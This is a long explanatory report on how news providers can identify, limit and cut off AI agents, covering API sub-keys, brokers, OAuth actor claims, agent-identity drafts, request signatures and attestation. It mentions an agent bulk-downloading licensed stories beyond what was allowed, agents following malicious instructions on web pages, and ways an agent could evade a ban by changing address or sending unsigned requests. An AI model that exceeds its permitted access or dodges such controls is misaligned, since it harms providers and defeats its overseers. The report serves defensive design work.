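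A broker also gathers valuable keys in one place. Hartman's main example of the danger is LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to hold their keys for AI services. In March 2026, attackers added a credential stealer to its software packages, in a campaign that Hartman says affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman cites the attack as a reason to use a better-designed broker that separates approving requests from handling keys. The attack is also a reason for a small newspaper to hesitate before running a broker at all. Another is that if the broker fails near deadline, all twelve reporters lose access to the wire service.

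The newspaper could pay another company to run the broker, but it should read its contract first, because using a hosted broker might itself breach terms like Thomson Reuters' from 2023.

### Comparing the four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can see the agent | Who can cut off only the agent | What someone must build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-key | The provider and customer, if the agent uses the right key | The provider or the customer | The provider: key settings, limits and counters |
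| Scoped token | The provider sees the registered program, but perhaps not which copy | The provider, and the user if the provider offers a setting | The provider: an authorization server, a consent screen and enforcement; the agent's developer: support for each provider's permissions |
| Narrowed token | The user who narrowed it; the provider, if a restriction identifies the agent | The provider, by blocking that branch; the customer, if the token needs its fresh approval | The provider: software to issue and check tokens; the customer or user: software to narrow them |
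| Broker | The customer | The customer | The customer: the broker, its passes and safe storage for the key |

For the wire service, sub-keys are probably the best first step. They would have been enough to stop Tuesday's downloads, and the newspaper's software can already send a key. Detailed permissions are worth the extra work for a provider whose customers need different limits for different tasks. Narrowable tokens make most sense when agents regularly pass work to other agents. A service can ask its customers whether their agents do this.

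Sub-keys also work well with a broker. The newspaper could keep two wire keys in its broker, one for reporters and one for all its agents. The wire service could then stop the agents at any hour without contacting anyone at the newspaper, and the newspaper could later work out which agent caused the trouble. The broker could also add each agent's handle to that agent's requests, so that the service could refuse requests from 7f3a and leave the other agents running.

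## Naming the human and the agent in one token

A handle such as 7f3a lets the wire service refuse one agent, but only the newspaper knows which reporter the agent works for. The licensed archive could identify both the agent and the reporter from a single token, because reporters already sign in there with their own staff accounts. OAuth supports most of this process. The reporter approves the agent on the archive's website, the agent authenticates separately, and the archive issues a token that identifies both.

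### From sign-in to token

Suppose the archive has registered the planning reporter's agent under the client identifier `research-agent`, and the agent's program has its own private key. OAuth's usual procedure, the authorization code grant, then works like this:

1. The program makes up a random string *v* and opens the archive's sign-in page in the reporter's browser. The page's address includes the agent's client identifier, the scopes it wants, and *c* = SHA-256(*v*), a hash from which nobody can practically recover *v*.
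2. The reporter signs in. The agent has no need of the password.
3. The archive shows the reporter the agent's name and the access it wants, and the reporter clicks "allow".
4. The archive sends the browser back to the agent's program with a code that works once and soon expires.
5. The program sends the code and *v* directly to the archive's authorization server, and signs with its private key to show that it is `research-agent`.
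6. The server checks the signature, hashes *v*, compares the result with *c*, and issues an access token. The agent sends this token with every search.

The code in step 4 travels through the browser, where other software might copy it. Anyone who copied it would also need *v* and the agent's private key to exchange the code for a token.

Steps 2 and 5 authenticate different parties. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the reporter sign in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey. It rules out long-lived shared secrets for the agent.

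The decoded token might look like this, with the times written out:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.archive.example",
  "aud": "https://api.archive.example",
  "sub": "reporter-07",
  "client_id": "research-agent",
  "scope": "articles.search articles.read",
  "iat": "Tuesday, 14:00",
  "exp": "Tuesday, 15:00",
  "jti": "t-58c2"
}
```

The issuer, audience and expiry fields work as they did in the newspaper's sign-on token, but the issuer is now the archive's authorization server and the audience is its API. The subject (`sub`) is the planning reporter, whose access the agent is using, and the client identifier (`client_id`) is the agent. The scopes allow searching and reading. The `iat` field gives the time of issue, and `jti` identifies this token. Kasselman and colleagues advise providers to log the `jti`, or a hash, instead of the full token, so that a leaked log doesn't contain working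 credentials.

The reporter searches the archive through an ordinary browser session, without this token, so the archive can distinguish the reporter's searches from the agent's. It can refuse requests from `research-agent` while the reporter keeps reading. A provider that has a personal account for each user and a separate registration for each agent may not need anything more elaborate.

### Token Exchange and the actor claim

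Suppose the newspaper sends all its archive searches through one program, `newsroom-tools`, which both the reporters and the agent use. The client identifier is then the same whether a reporter or the agent is searching.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones and colleagues that distinguishes impersonation from delegation, defines another field for this case, the `act` (actor) claim. The standard, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program exchange the tokens it has for a new one. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the reporter, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks the tokens and applies its own rules on whether this agent may act for this reporter. The reporter's token can include a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party that is allowed to do so. If the server approves the request,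 it issues a token whose `act` claim identifies the agent.

The server could also issue an impersonation token, which leaves the agent out:

| Field | Impersonation token | Delegation token | What the archive learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `login.archive.example` | `login.archive.example` | Which server issued the token |
| `aud` | `api.archive.example` | `api.archive.example` | That the token is meant for this API |
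| `sub` | `reporter-07` | `reporter-07` | Whose access the request uses |
| `client_id` | `newsroom-tools` | `newsroom-tools` | Which registered program obtained the token |
| `scope` | Search and read | Search and read | What the token allows |
| `exp` | 15:00 | 15:00 | When it stops working |
| `act` | Absent | `agent-7f3a` | Whether someone else is acting for the reporter, and who |

Only the last field differs. With the impersonation token, the archive's log shows the planning reporter using the newsroom's usual program. To stop the downloads, the archive would have to refuse the reporter, the program, or the two in combination, and any of these would keep the reporter from searching that way. With the delegation token, the archive can refuse `agent-7f3a` without blocking the reporter.

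### When the agent calls a sub-agent

An agent that passes work to another agent adds a layer. Suppose the research agent asks a sub-agent, `agent-b210`, to read the archive's coverage of planning appeals. The sub-agent sends the authorization server the research agent's delegation token, along with a token of its own, and gets back one that includes these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "reporter-07",
  "act": {
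    "sub": "agent-b210",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-7f3a"
    }
  }
}
```

The order is easy to misread, because the most recent actor is on the outside. The reporter authorised `agent-7f3a`, which passed the work to `agent-b210`, and `agent-b210` is sending the request.

The archive should base access decisions on the top-level fields and the outermost actor, checking whether `agent-b210` may read these articles for `reporter-07`. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, the inner entry is for information only. It belongs in the log, where it may later help explain how the sub-agent became involved.

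This rule is awkward for a provider that wants to cut off an agent and all its sub-agents, because refusing `agent-7f3a` at the API leaves the sub-agent running. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is slightly less strict and lets a provider apply its own policy to the inner entries. Using an inner entry to refuse a request seems safer than using it to grant one, since a false entry could then make an agent lose access but not gain it. The archive can also act earlier by having its authorization server reject any exchange that involves `agent-7f3a`. That would stop new sub-agents from getting tokens, but existing tokens would have to be handled separately.

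The original agent can also become a past actor in the token without creating any sub-agents. In an example from McGuinness, Alice authorises an agent to book a business trip. Inside the booking company's systems, a booking tool obtains a new token and becomes the outermost actor, although Alice is still the subject. The same could happen if an agent reached the archive through an MCP server that exchanged tokens on its behalf. The archive's API would then treat the MCP server as the current actor. A rule against the agent would work better at the authorization server that handles the exchange, because the token being exchanged there is still the agent's.

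### Drafts that fill the gaps

Token Exchange has no page where a user approves a particular agent, and its `act` claim can be as brief as a single name. Several Internet-Drafts propose ways to fill these gaps. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless replaced. A working group can adopt a draft, which commits the group to developing it but doesn't make it a standard. The OAuth working group held a series of meetings in September and October 2026 on questions about agents. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

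If a chat application hosts several agents, the reporter may approve the application without learning which agent will do the searching. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) adds a `requested_agent` field to the request that opens the archive's sign-in page. The archive checks that it recognises the agent, and can then show the reporter the application, the agent and the access requested. Before exchanging the authorization code for a new token, the authorization server checks that the agent's own token matches the agent the reporter approved. The new token has the reporter in `sub`, the application in `azp` (authorized party) and the agent in `act`.

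Senarath's draft allows the archive to display the consent screen but doesn't require it to, which is odd in a proposal about explicit consent. The draft also describes the final step in two ways. In one, the agent requests the token itself. In the other, the application requests it and attaches the agent's token, so the application must have a copy of the agent's token. In that case, the archive would have good evidence that the application held the agent's token, but weaker evidence that the agent took part.

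Another gap is what the agent's name means. Two newspapers could each have an `agent-7f3a`, and the archive might refuse the wrong one. McGuinness would require an issuer inside the `act` claim and recommends a type as well:

```
"act": {
  "iss": "https://login.newspaper.example",
  "sub": "agent-7f3a",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

The archive would identify the agent by issuer and name together. It wouldn't treat similar names as evidence that two agents are the same unless it had a rule linking them. The `sub_profile` field is the label that the wire service lacked on Tuesday. If the field is missing, a provider with different rules for people, services and agents must treat the actor as unclassified and should apply its more restrictive policy. That would give the newspaper a reason to label its football script too.

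The profile lets each provider decide which agents may act for which people. It covers only JWTs, but a provider that issues opaque reference tokens can return the same information when its API looks up a token.

Approving agents one provider at a time also takes work. Twelve reporters, each with one agent that used three providers, would have 36 consent screens to read in total. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets the newspaper's sign-on system approve the agents instead. The planning reporter signs in at work as usual, and the sign-on system issues a signed statement of who the reporter is. The agent's program exchanges that statement for a grant addressed to the archive. The archive's authorization server checks the newspaper's signature, finds the reporter's account and issues its own access token.

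Kasselman and colleagues explain that this works where all the authorization servers trust the same sign-on system, typically within a company that uses many online services. The archive already trusts the newspaper's sign-on system to admit reporters, but it would have to extend that trust to grants for agents. The newspaper could then refuse to approve an agent it didn't recognize. Someone with a private subscription usually has no employer to vouch for their agent and would still need the archive's consent screen.

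Kasselman and colleagues combine these and other methods in a framework called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), which defines no new protocol. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, a web-style address, and a credential tied to it, which should be short-lived. The language model must not have access to the credentials, so that an attacker can't get it to reveal them. They call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, which would rule out the way the wire service works now.

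AIMS also requires audit logs to record at least the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the access decision and the time. With such a log, a provider could tell the newspaper's lawyers which agent downloaded the stories and for which user, not just that the newspaper had downloaded them.

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group, which deals with identities for running software, has adopted AIMS, and by 9 September 2026 its own document had replaced the individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues. NIST likewise expects many uses of agents to fit existing methods of delegating access. It also uses the draft's term in the title of the second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October.

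| Proposal | What it adds | What the archive must change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of draft | The user's approval of a particular agent | Keep a list of recognised agents, verify their tokens, and support a new consent request and token request | Individual draft; the May 2025 version was due to expire on 3 November 2025 |
| Actor Profile | An issuer and a type for each actor | Issue and read the longer `act` claim, and decide which issuers to trust | Individual draft; the April 2026 version was due to expire on 1 November 2026 |
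| Identity Assertion grant | Approval through the customer's sign-on system | Accept the customer's signed grants and match its users to accounts | OAuth working group draft as of September 2026 |
| AIMS | A framework built from existing standards | Use OAuth for agents, replace their static keys and secrets, and keep fuller logs | Adopted by the WIMSE working group |

These proposals put the agent in different fields. AIMS uses `client_id`. Senarath puts the agent in `act` and the application in `azp`. McGuinness also uses `act`, and insists that `client_id` identifies a registered program and never an actor. An archive that reads only `client_id` might therefore refuse a whole chat application when it meant to refuse one agent. McGuinness also warns against assuming that the client is the actor when `act` is missing. For now, an archive would do well to tell agents' developers which field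 it uses, and to log both `client_id` and `act`.

In February, Booth and colleagues asked the public which metadata about an agent is essential to record. The drafts since then have narrowed the options but have not settled the question.

### Separate tokens for the user, the agent and the permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, an early 2025 paper by South and co-authors, instead proposes dividing the information among three tokens. The first is the ID token that a user already gets from OpenID Connect, a sign-in system built on OAuth. The second describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and specifies what the agent may do for the user.

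At the archive, the delegation token would connect the planning reporter to `agent-7f3a` and allow the agent to search and read until five o'clock. The newspaper could replace that token on Wednesday without reissuing the description of the agent. The archive would have to check that all three belonged together, or an agent with a bad record could present another agent's description. The archive would also receive more information than a short `act` claim contains, which increases the privacy risks.

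South and co-authors also want to turn permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. The reporter might write "find old stories about the developer, but don't download the whole archive". Software could propose a permission to search and read 500 articles a day, and the reporter or an administrator could correct it before the archive relied on it. The paper presents a design, so it doesn't measure how often people would notice a bad translation.

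The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), to which South contributed, gives a fairly positive assessment of existing standards for agents that work within one organisation's systems. It finds larger gaps when agents cross organisations, work for long periods without a user present, or delegate to other agents. The newspaper's agent often does the first two, and it does the third whenever it starts a sub-agent.

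In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the paper to NIST as a "call to action" and said that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. This fits what news providers offer. TT registers programs separately and MT Newswires signs in individual users, but neither has published a token with an `act` claim.

### Reconstructing what happened

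A token covers one step, while a dispute may involve many. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents went wrong.

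Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party keep records of its own part and that requests carry a shared identifier. The newspaper's systems would record the reporter's instruction, the agent's systems would record its decisions and delegations, and the archive would record the result. An auditor could later match these records. They prefer a record store separate from the agent, because an agent's account of its own actions can't settle a dispute with a third party.

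The proposal covers using the records to investigate after the event, not to block requests as they arrive. It would therefore help the newspaper's lawyers investigating on Wednesday more than the wire service receiving the requests on Tuesday.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group that would standardise the format of the records and how requests carry the shared identifier. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

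AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and barred presentations of draft solutions. It is unclear whether a working group will follow. The architecture was still an individual draft in September, and providers have no AUDIT standard to adopt.

### Where the names can mislead

A client identifier may cover many agents, as it does when developers share the registration that Scalekit holds with MT Newswires. An agent platform could, for example, serve a thousand newsrooms under the single identifier `agent-cloud`. According to Flanagan, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed at the same November meeting how OAuth fails to distinguish clearly between a piece of software and one running instance of it.

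The archive can refuse requests that combine `agent-cloud` with `reporter-07` instead of refusing the whole platform. This stops all the agents that the planning reporter runs there, without affecting other users. To tell the reporter's agents apart, the archive would need a separate identifier for each agent instance.

The wire service can't use the same rule yet, because the account there belongs to the whole newspaper. If `sub` identified the newspaper, the combination would cover the agents of all twelve reporters. The newspaper could instead issue a different random `sub` for each reporter and keep the list of names to itself. Flanagan notes that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and here the wire service would need only a stable string for each reporter to refuse that reporter's agent.

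The `sub` field shows whose access the agent is using, but it can also suggest more human involvement than there was. The reporter may have clicked "allow" without reading the screen, and the agent may have chosen four hundred searches since. With the Identity Assertion grant, the reporter may have seen no screen at all, because the newspaper grants access by policy. A valid delegation token therefore doesn't show that a person chose each search, which the archive's licence may require.

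For riskier requests, such as a bulk export, Kasselman and colleagues suggest a separate confirmation. The archive's authorization server could send a notification to the reporter's phone and issue the new permission only after the reporter accepts. An agent that controls the laptop's browser can't accept a notification on the phone. A click in the agent's own window isn't enough under AIMS, because the authorization server itself has to grant the permission. Kasselman and colleagues concede that mid-task confirmations may need further design work.

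The actor's name is only as reliable as the issuer that wrote it. If the newspaper's server gives all its agents the name `agent-7f3a`, the signature will still verify, but the archive won't be able to refuse one agent without refusing them all. Inner names are even weaker evidence because, as McGuinness points out, an issuer may copy them from an earlier token without authenticating those agents itself.

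Limits on later agents can depend on trust in the same way. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft on agents that work across companies, observes that often only the issuer's policy prevents a later agent from getting more authority than an earlier one. The provider can't verify this limit from the token. With Biscuit tokens, it can check the whole chain. For tokens with a nested `act` claim, the archive could accept chains only from issuers it has a contract with, and set its own maximum for each reporter regardless of what the token allows.

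Some chains also lose the names before they reach the provider. In May, Sweeney asked AUDIT's organisers for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key. The newspaper's broker creates such a chain because it searches the wire with the newspaper's key. Even if the agent gives the broker a token that identifies both the reporter and the agent, the wire service will see the names only if the broker forwards them and the service agrees to read them.

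## Proving which software is making the request

A signed token is still a bearer credential unless its issuer ties it to a key. The planning reporter's agent could also sign every request with its own private key. A copied signature is much less useful than a copied token, because it can be limited to one request and set to expire within a minute.

### How a request signature works

*HTTP Message Signatures*, which the IETF published in February 2024 as RFC 9421, standardises the method. The agent's program chooses which parts of the request to protect and writes them out, one per line. For page 212 of the housing stories, the text might look like this (with the times written out and the key's identifier shortened):

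```
"@method": GET
"@authority": api.wire.example
"@path": /v1/stories
"@query": ?q=housing&from=2015-01-01&page=212
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query");
    created=14:00:00;expires=14:01:00;keyid="k-91"
```

The program signs this text and adds two headers to the request. One repeats the last line to show the wire service what the signature covers, and the other contains the signature. The service rebuilds the text from the request it received and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. If someone has changed `page=212` to `page=213`, the service builds a different text and the check fails.

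The signature protects only the listed parts of the request from changes. The path ends before the question mark, so without the `@query` line, someone who copied the signature could attach it to a different search. The text above leaves out the wire key. Adding a line for the `Authorization` header would show that the agent signed a request containing that key.

Someone could still replay the whole request unchanged, but only until the signature expires after one minute. To prevent replays entirely, the agent can include a nonce, a number it uses only once, and the service can reject any request whose nonce it has already received. The service then has to store each nonce until the signature expires.

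### Web Bot Auth and its adoption

The wire service also needs to get the public key and find out whose it is. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol for this called Web Bot Auth. The agent adds a `Signature-Agent` header containing a web address. The service fetches a list of public keys from that address and uses the one whose hash matches `keyid`. The service must treat the address as an unverified claim until it has checked the keys.

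The address identifies the agent, so a platform can replace its signing keys without losing its reputation. If the reporter's agent runs on a platform called Example Labs, the wire service could refuse requests that combine the newspaper's key with a valid Example Labs signature. Reporters searching in the usual way would keep their access, but the newspaper's other agents on that platform would be blocked too unless Example Labs gave each agent its own address.

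According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at the address. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. An agent can also easily evade a ban on a public website by abandoning its address and setting up another. A wire service can enforce a ban more easily because the agent still needs a subscriber's key. The service could ask the newspaper which addresses may use its subscription and refuse signatures from any others.

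The protocol sets fairly loose limits on replay. It requires the signature to cover either the host or the full address, and recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. A signature that covers only the host works for any path on that host until it expires, so a copy made on Tuesday afternoon might still work on Wednesday morning. Agents can sign more of the request and set an earlier expiry time.

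A content delivery network, a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors, can verify signatures for the provider. Cloudflare does this in its firewall and bot management products, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The post reports that Cloudflare accepts one signature algorithm, recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, and does not check nonces, so an attacker could replay a request before its signature expires. A provider that relies on such a network must also block requests that bypass it.

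ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests by the end of 2025, but few other agents do so consistently. A provider that relied on signatures to identify agents would therefore miss most of them.

The protocol is still a draft. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group has an approved charter, and it took over Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group's version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), still uses the `Signature-Agent` header and a published list of keys. According to the blog post, the group aimed to submit finished specifications for approval by 30 April, so it is behind schedule.

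*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that separates wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender. This would suit a public website that only needs to limit traffic. The wire service needs to refuse one agent while still serving the rest of the newsroom, which is harder if that agent has no stable name.

### Tokens tied to a key

Web Bot Auth can identify an agent that has never dealt with the provider, while Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects a token the provider has already issued.

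When the research agent's program requests a token from the archive, it proves that it holds a private key, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With each search, the program sends the token and a short signed statement. The statement contains the request's method, its address without the query, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The archive checks that the signature matches the public key whose hash is in the token.

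Mutual TLS ties the token to a connection instead. On an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the agent's program presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server can then issue a token that works only with that certificate.

According to *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), the drawback of mutual TLS is that it authenticates the connection and not each request. If a service uses a content delivery network, the network ends the agent's connection at its own servers and opens another to the service, so the service doesn't receive the agent's certificate unless the network forwards the certificate's details. The network usually does pass on a signature in a request header.

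Neither method separates the agent from the reporter if both search through `newsroom-tools` with the same key.

### AAuth

Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, designed AAuth to give every running agent an identity that any provider can verify. An issuer, which Hardt calls an agent provider, assigns the agent an identifier and signs an agent token that links the identifier to the agent's public key. The newspaper could be the issuer and name its research agent `aauth:research.7f3a@newspaper.example`. The agent signs every request and attaches the token, which should last no more than 24 hours.

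The agent's identity is independent of the reporter's password and the wire key. To connect that identity to the newspaper's subscription, the wire service answers the agent's first request with a link to a page where someone at the newspaper signs in and approves the agent. From then on, the service recognises the agent by its token and signature, without an API key.

With the signature and token alone, the service could limit this agent to 500 stories a day, log its requests separately or refuse it. A sub-agent gets its own identifier, and its token also names its parent, so the service can refuse `research.7f3a` and its sub-agents together. It couldn't do this with unrelated instance numbers. Other agents and the twelve reporters would keep their access.

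AAuth has five access modes, and a provider can use different ones for different parts of its service:

| Mode | What the provider learns | Who establishes it | Whether the provider sees the agent's identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent | The agent's issuer | Yes |
| Resource-managed | Which person | The provider's own sign-in | Yes |
| Person identity | Which person | A person server | No |
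| Person-server authorization | The person and the access they agreed to | A person server | No |
| Federated authorization | The person and a policy decision | The provider's access server | No, but its access server does |

A person server is a system that a person or organisation chooses to represent it and manage its agents' permissions. Hardt hides the agent's identifier in the last three modes so that providers can't favour one company's agents and people can switch agents without losing their history. This answers one of the objections to compulsory disclosure, but it makes it harder for a provider to stop a particular agent. The provider can refuse the agent's public key, but this works only until the agent changes keys. If the token identifies an organisation, the provider can refuse that organisation, but at the newspaper that would stop every agent.

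The wire service would therefore do best with one of the first two modes. It would also need to require signatures to cover the query, as any search service should. AAuth lets a provider add this requirement, but by default a signature must cover only the method, host, path and the header containing the token.

A signature is valid for 60 seconds by default, and the provider may reject duplicate requests. The draft suggests treating two requests as duplicates if they have the same key, creation time, method, host and path. Creation times are in whole seconds, so pages 212 and 213 of the housing results would count as duplicates if the agent requested both in the same second. The provider could avoid this by comparing the queries too.

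The draft is also inconsistent about who may issue an agent token. One part lets a user-hosted agent issue its own, while an appendix requires a separate issuer. A provider can protect itself from agents that issue their own tokens by accepting only issuers that its customers have named.

AAuth is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Its September 2026 version lists four implementations and describes them all as exploratory.

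### Fitting AAuth to a working fleet

*AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet* (2026), published on the entrepreneur Joi Ito's website, describes what AAuth would change for a group of agents that already work together. Some write code overnight, and others review it or sort tasks. The agents compiled the account from a survey of the running systems. It's a plan dated 31 August, so it shows what adoption might involve but not whether the finished system works.

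The agents share a task tracker, and one bearer token gives full access to it. Each agent states its own name when it writes an entry. Some entries authorize actions, such as the label `designed-ready`, which allows an unattended agent to start work on a task. Only two programs are supposed to add that label, but the tracker accepts it from anyone with the token.

The plan puts a program in front of the tracker to verify AAuth signatures and apply rules for each agent. For example, the agent that sorts tasks could only comment and add two particular labels. Another set of programs would hold the agents' private keys and sign requests for them, so neither the agents nor the tracker would need to change. The plan would start with ten agent identities.

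The original plan did not protect the signing programs enough. Any process on the machine that can request a signature from one of them can act as that program's agent. The revised plan therefore makes each signing program check which local account each request comes from.

The plan's rules depend on agents' names, which AAuth hides in its person-server modes, so the rules would stop working for any operation moved to one of those modes. Two revisions of the plan had this problem before Hardt pointed it out. The plan now keeps sensitive labels in the agent identity mode permanently and uses the person server for approvals, where the person matters more than the agent.

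An earlier version covered only signature checking. The revised version adds tests with expired tokens and altered requests. It also adds automatic renewal of agent tokens, because the fleet would stop within a day if they expired. The estimated time for this first phase is a few weeks, which may be manageable for a newspaper with a developer but is a lot of work for one whose agent needed only a pasted key.

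### Products, platforms and running copies

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that when a platform's agents all share one client identifier, such as `agent-cloud`, tokens also identify the running copy of the agent.

The platform, or another party that checks its agents, assigns each copy of an agent an identifier such as `sess-9f2c`. The identifier must be unique among all the copies that party vouches for, stay the same for the life of the copy and never be reassigned to another. It can't be derived from the agent's key, because then a routine key change would make the same agent look new. The authorization server puts the identifier in the token's `act` claim when the agent acts for a user.

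The archive could then refuse `sess-9f2c` and leave the reporter's other agents running. But a copy may last only one session or task. If the reporter closes the session and starts another, the agent returns as `sess-a016` with the same instructions. McGuinness recommends short lifetimes for privacy, since a long-lived identifier lets a provider build a long history. The archive might therefore refuse the copy first, then refuse that user's agents on the platform if the downloads resume.

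A registered platform must supply evidence about the copy of the software whenever it requests a new token. Otherwise, it could avoid the scheme by leaving out the identifier. The platform can agree exceptions for requests that don't come from agents. Renewals follow separate rules and may rely on the original evidence.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) covers agents that last for weeks or months. An employee might create one for a team's chat channel but usually can't issue credentials for outside services. Carleton observes that companies therefore often share one credential among all their agents.

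Under this proposal, an administrator sets up trust once by telling the archive's authorization server which issuer signs for the newspaper's agents. The platform must use a different issuer for each customer. When a reporter creates an agent, the platform assigns it an opaque, permanent identifier, such as `7f3d9a2e`, and nobody has to notify the archive.

The agent later presents a JWT signed by the platform, with the newspaper's issuer in `iss` and the agent's identifier in `sub`. The archive accepts the JWT even if the identifier is new. The JWT can also include the agent's name, groups and roles, which the archive matches to its own permissions. The agent receives a short-lived access token and must present another signed JWT to get the next one.

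An "opaque" identifier has no meaning the archive may rely on. Renaming the agent from "Housing research" to "Council research" doesn't change the identifier, and the platform can't give that identifier to another agent later. The archive can refuse that combination of issuer and identifier without affecting the newspaper's other agents. It can also refuse the newspaper's issuer without affecting other customers on the platform. How quickly a retired agent loses access depends on how long its existing credentials last.

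The main gap in Carleton's draft for the planning reporter is that it covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves access on behalf of a user to other work. The signed JWT is also a bearer credential, and Carleton hasn't settled how to tie it to a key. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, describes the draft as exploratory, and many of its sections are placeholders.

### Attestation

All these identifiers depend on someone's word about which software holds the key. Attestation is a way to check that word. Evidence about the software goes to a verifier, which compares it with what it expects and signs a result that others can use. With an agent on a cloud platform, the process might work like this:

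1. The agent's program creates a key pair on the machine where it runs.
2. The machine's processor measures the software as it loads, by computing a hash of it. The processor signs a report containing that hash and the agent's public key.
3. The verifier checks that the report comes from a genuine processor and compares the hash with the one for the approved release.
4. If they match, the verifier signs a statement with the agent's identifier, its software version and its public key.
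5. The agent sends the statement to the archive's authorization server, along with a fresh signature from its private key.
6. The server checks both signatures, decides whether it trusts the verifier and issues a token tied to the agent's key.

The report in step 2 is the evidence, and the signed statement in step 4 is the result. Step 5 stops someone who has copied the statement from using it without the private key.

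*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, a draft from the OAuth working group, covers the last two steps. The software maker's server signs a statement containing the public key of one copy of the software, and that copy signs a proof that it holds the private key. According to McGuinness, the draft doesn't define how to describe the copy in the resulting access token. The authorization server could identify the copy, but the archive's API might not be able to. McGuinness's profile adds the missing identifier.

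The profile describes three kinds of assurance. A platform can vouch for its own agents from its own records, a verifier can use evidence from hardware, or a party independent of the platform can do the checking. The profile doesn't require hardware evidence, but a platform that vouches for its own agents must not present this as either of the other two kinds.

An agent on the reporter's laptop usually has the weakest form of this evidence. The platform can confirm that it started a session for the reporter's account and linked that session to a key, but not that the software on the laptop is unaltered. Anyone who steals the reporter's platform password may be able to get valid evidence for a key of their own.

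Software versions are hard to establish. The profile lets the verifier name the agent's main model, but the agent may send some steps to other models. After an upgrade, the platform must obtain fresh evidence before it requests another token, but the authorization server can't directly check that it did. Tokens issued before the upgrade also keep the old model's name until they expire. If the agent calls a model on another company's server, a hash of the agent's own software doesn't cover that model.

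Even perfect evidence about the software wouldn't have prevented Tuesday's downloads, because an agent running an approved release can still misinterpret its instructions or follow malicious ones in a web page. The table shows how much the wire service would learn from each kind of valid proof if it came with the request for page 212.

| Proof | What the wire service would learn | What could still be true |
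|---|---|---|
| Request signature from a known key | Something able to use that key signed the listed parts | Another program on the laptop asked for the signature |
| Web Bot Auth signature | The key appears at Example Labs' address | Thousands of customers' agents use the same address |
| AAuth agent token | The issuer linked the key to `research.7f3a` | The issuer gave several agents that identifier |
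| Platform's statement about a copy | The platform's records connect the key to that copy and its main model | The records are out of date |
| Hardware evidence | A genuine processor loaded software with the expected hash | The software received bad instructions |

The hardware also can't measure whether software is an agent. McGuinness lets the party that vouches for the software decide whether it is an agent, a script or an assistive tool. One platform could reasonably label the football script an agent because a model wrote it, while another might label it a script because no model chooses its requests.

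### Unsigned requests and proof of a person

A missing signature is poor evidence that a person sent a request, even though a valid one can be decent evidence that an agent did. Suppose agents send 1,000 of a provider's 10,000 requests and sign 300 of those 1,000. The other 700 are among the 9,700 unsigned requests. Learning that a request is unsigned therefore lowers the probability that an agent sent it only slightly, from 10% to about 7%.

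If the wire service refuses the research agent's signature but still accepts the wire key alone, the agent can also get around the ban by sending unsigned requests. To prevent this, the service could require a signature on every request that uses the key, including those from the newsroom's search program. That would keep the agent out unless it could get the search program to sign its requests. The search program's signature still wouldn't show whether a person typed the search.

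Some providers might prefer to ask for proof that a person is present. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, develops standards for passkeys, which replace passwords with key pairs. When the planning reporter signs in to the archive, the archive sends a random number. The reporter touches a security key or unlocks a phone, and the device signs the number, the website's identity and some flags. One flag indicates that a person was present, and another that the device verified its user, for example with a fingerprint or PIN.

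An agent can't pass this check with a stolen password. But after the reporter signs in, an agent that controls the browser can use the session for hours. The touch at nine in the morning shows that someone was at the device then, but not who chose a search at two in the afternoon.

Asking for a touch before every search would slow down both the agent and the reporter. It still wouldn't show who wrote the search, because the agent could fill in the form and wait for the reporter to touch the key. The archive could tie the approval to a particular search by including a hash of that search in the number the device signs. But the usual passkey prompt shows the website's name, not the query, so the reporter might approve a search without reading it.

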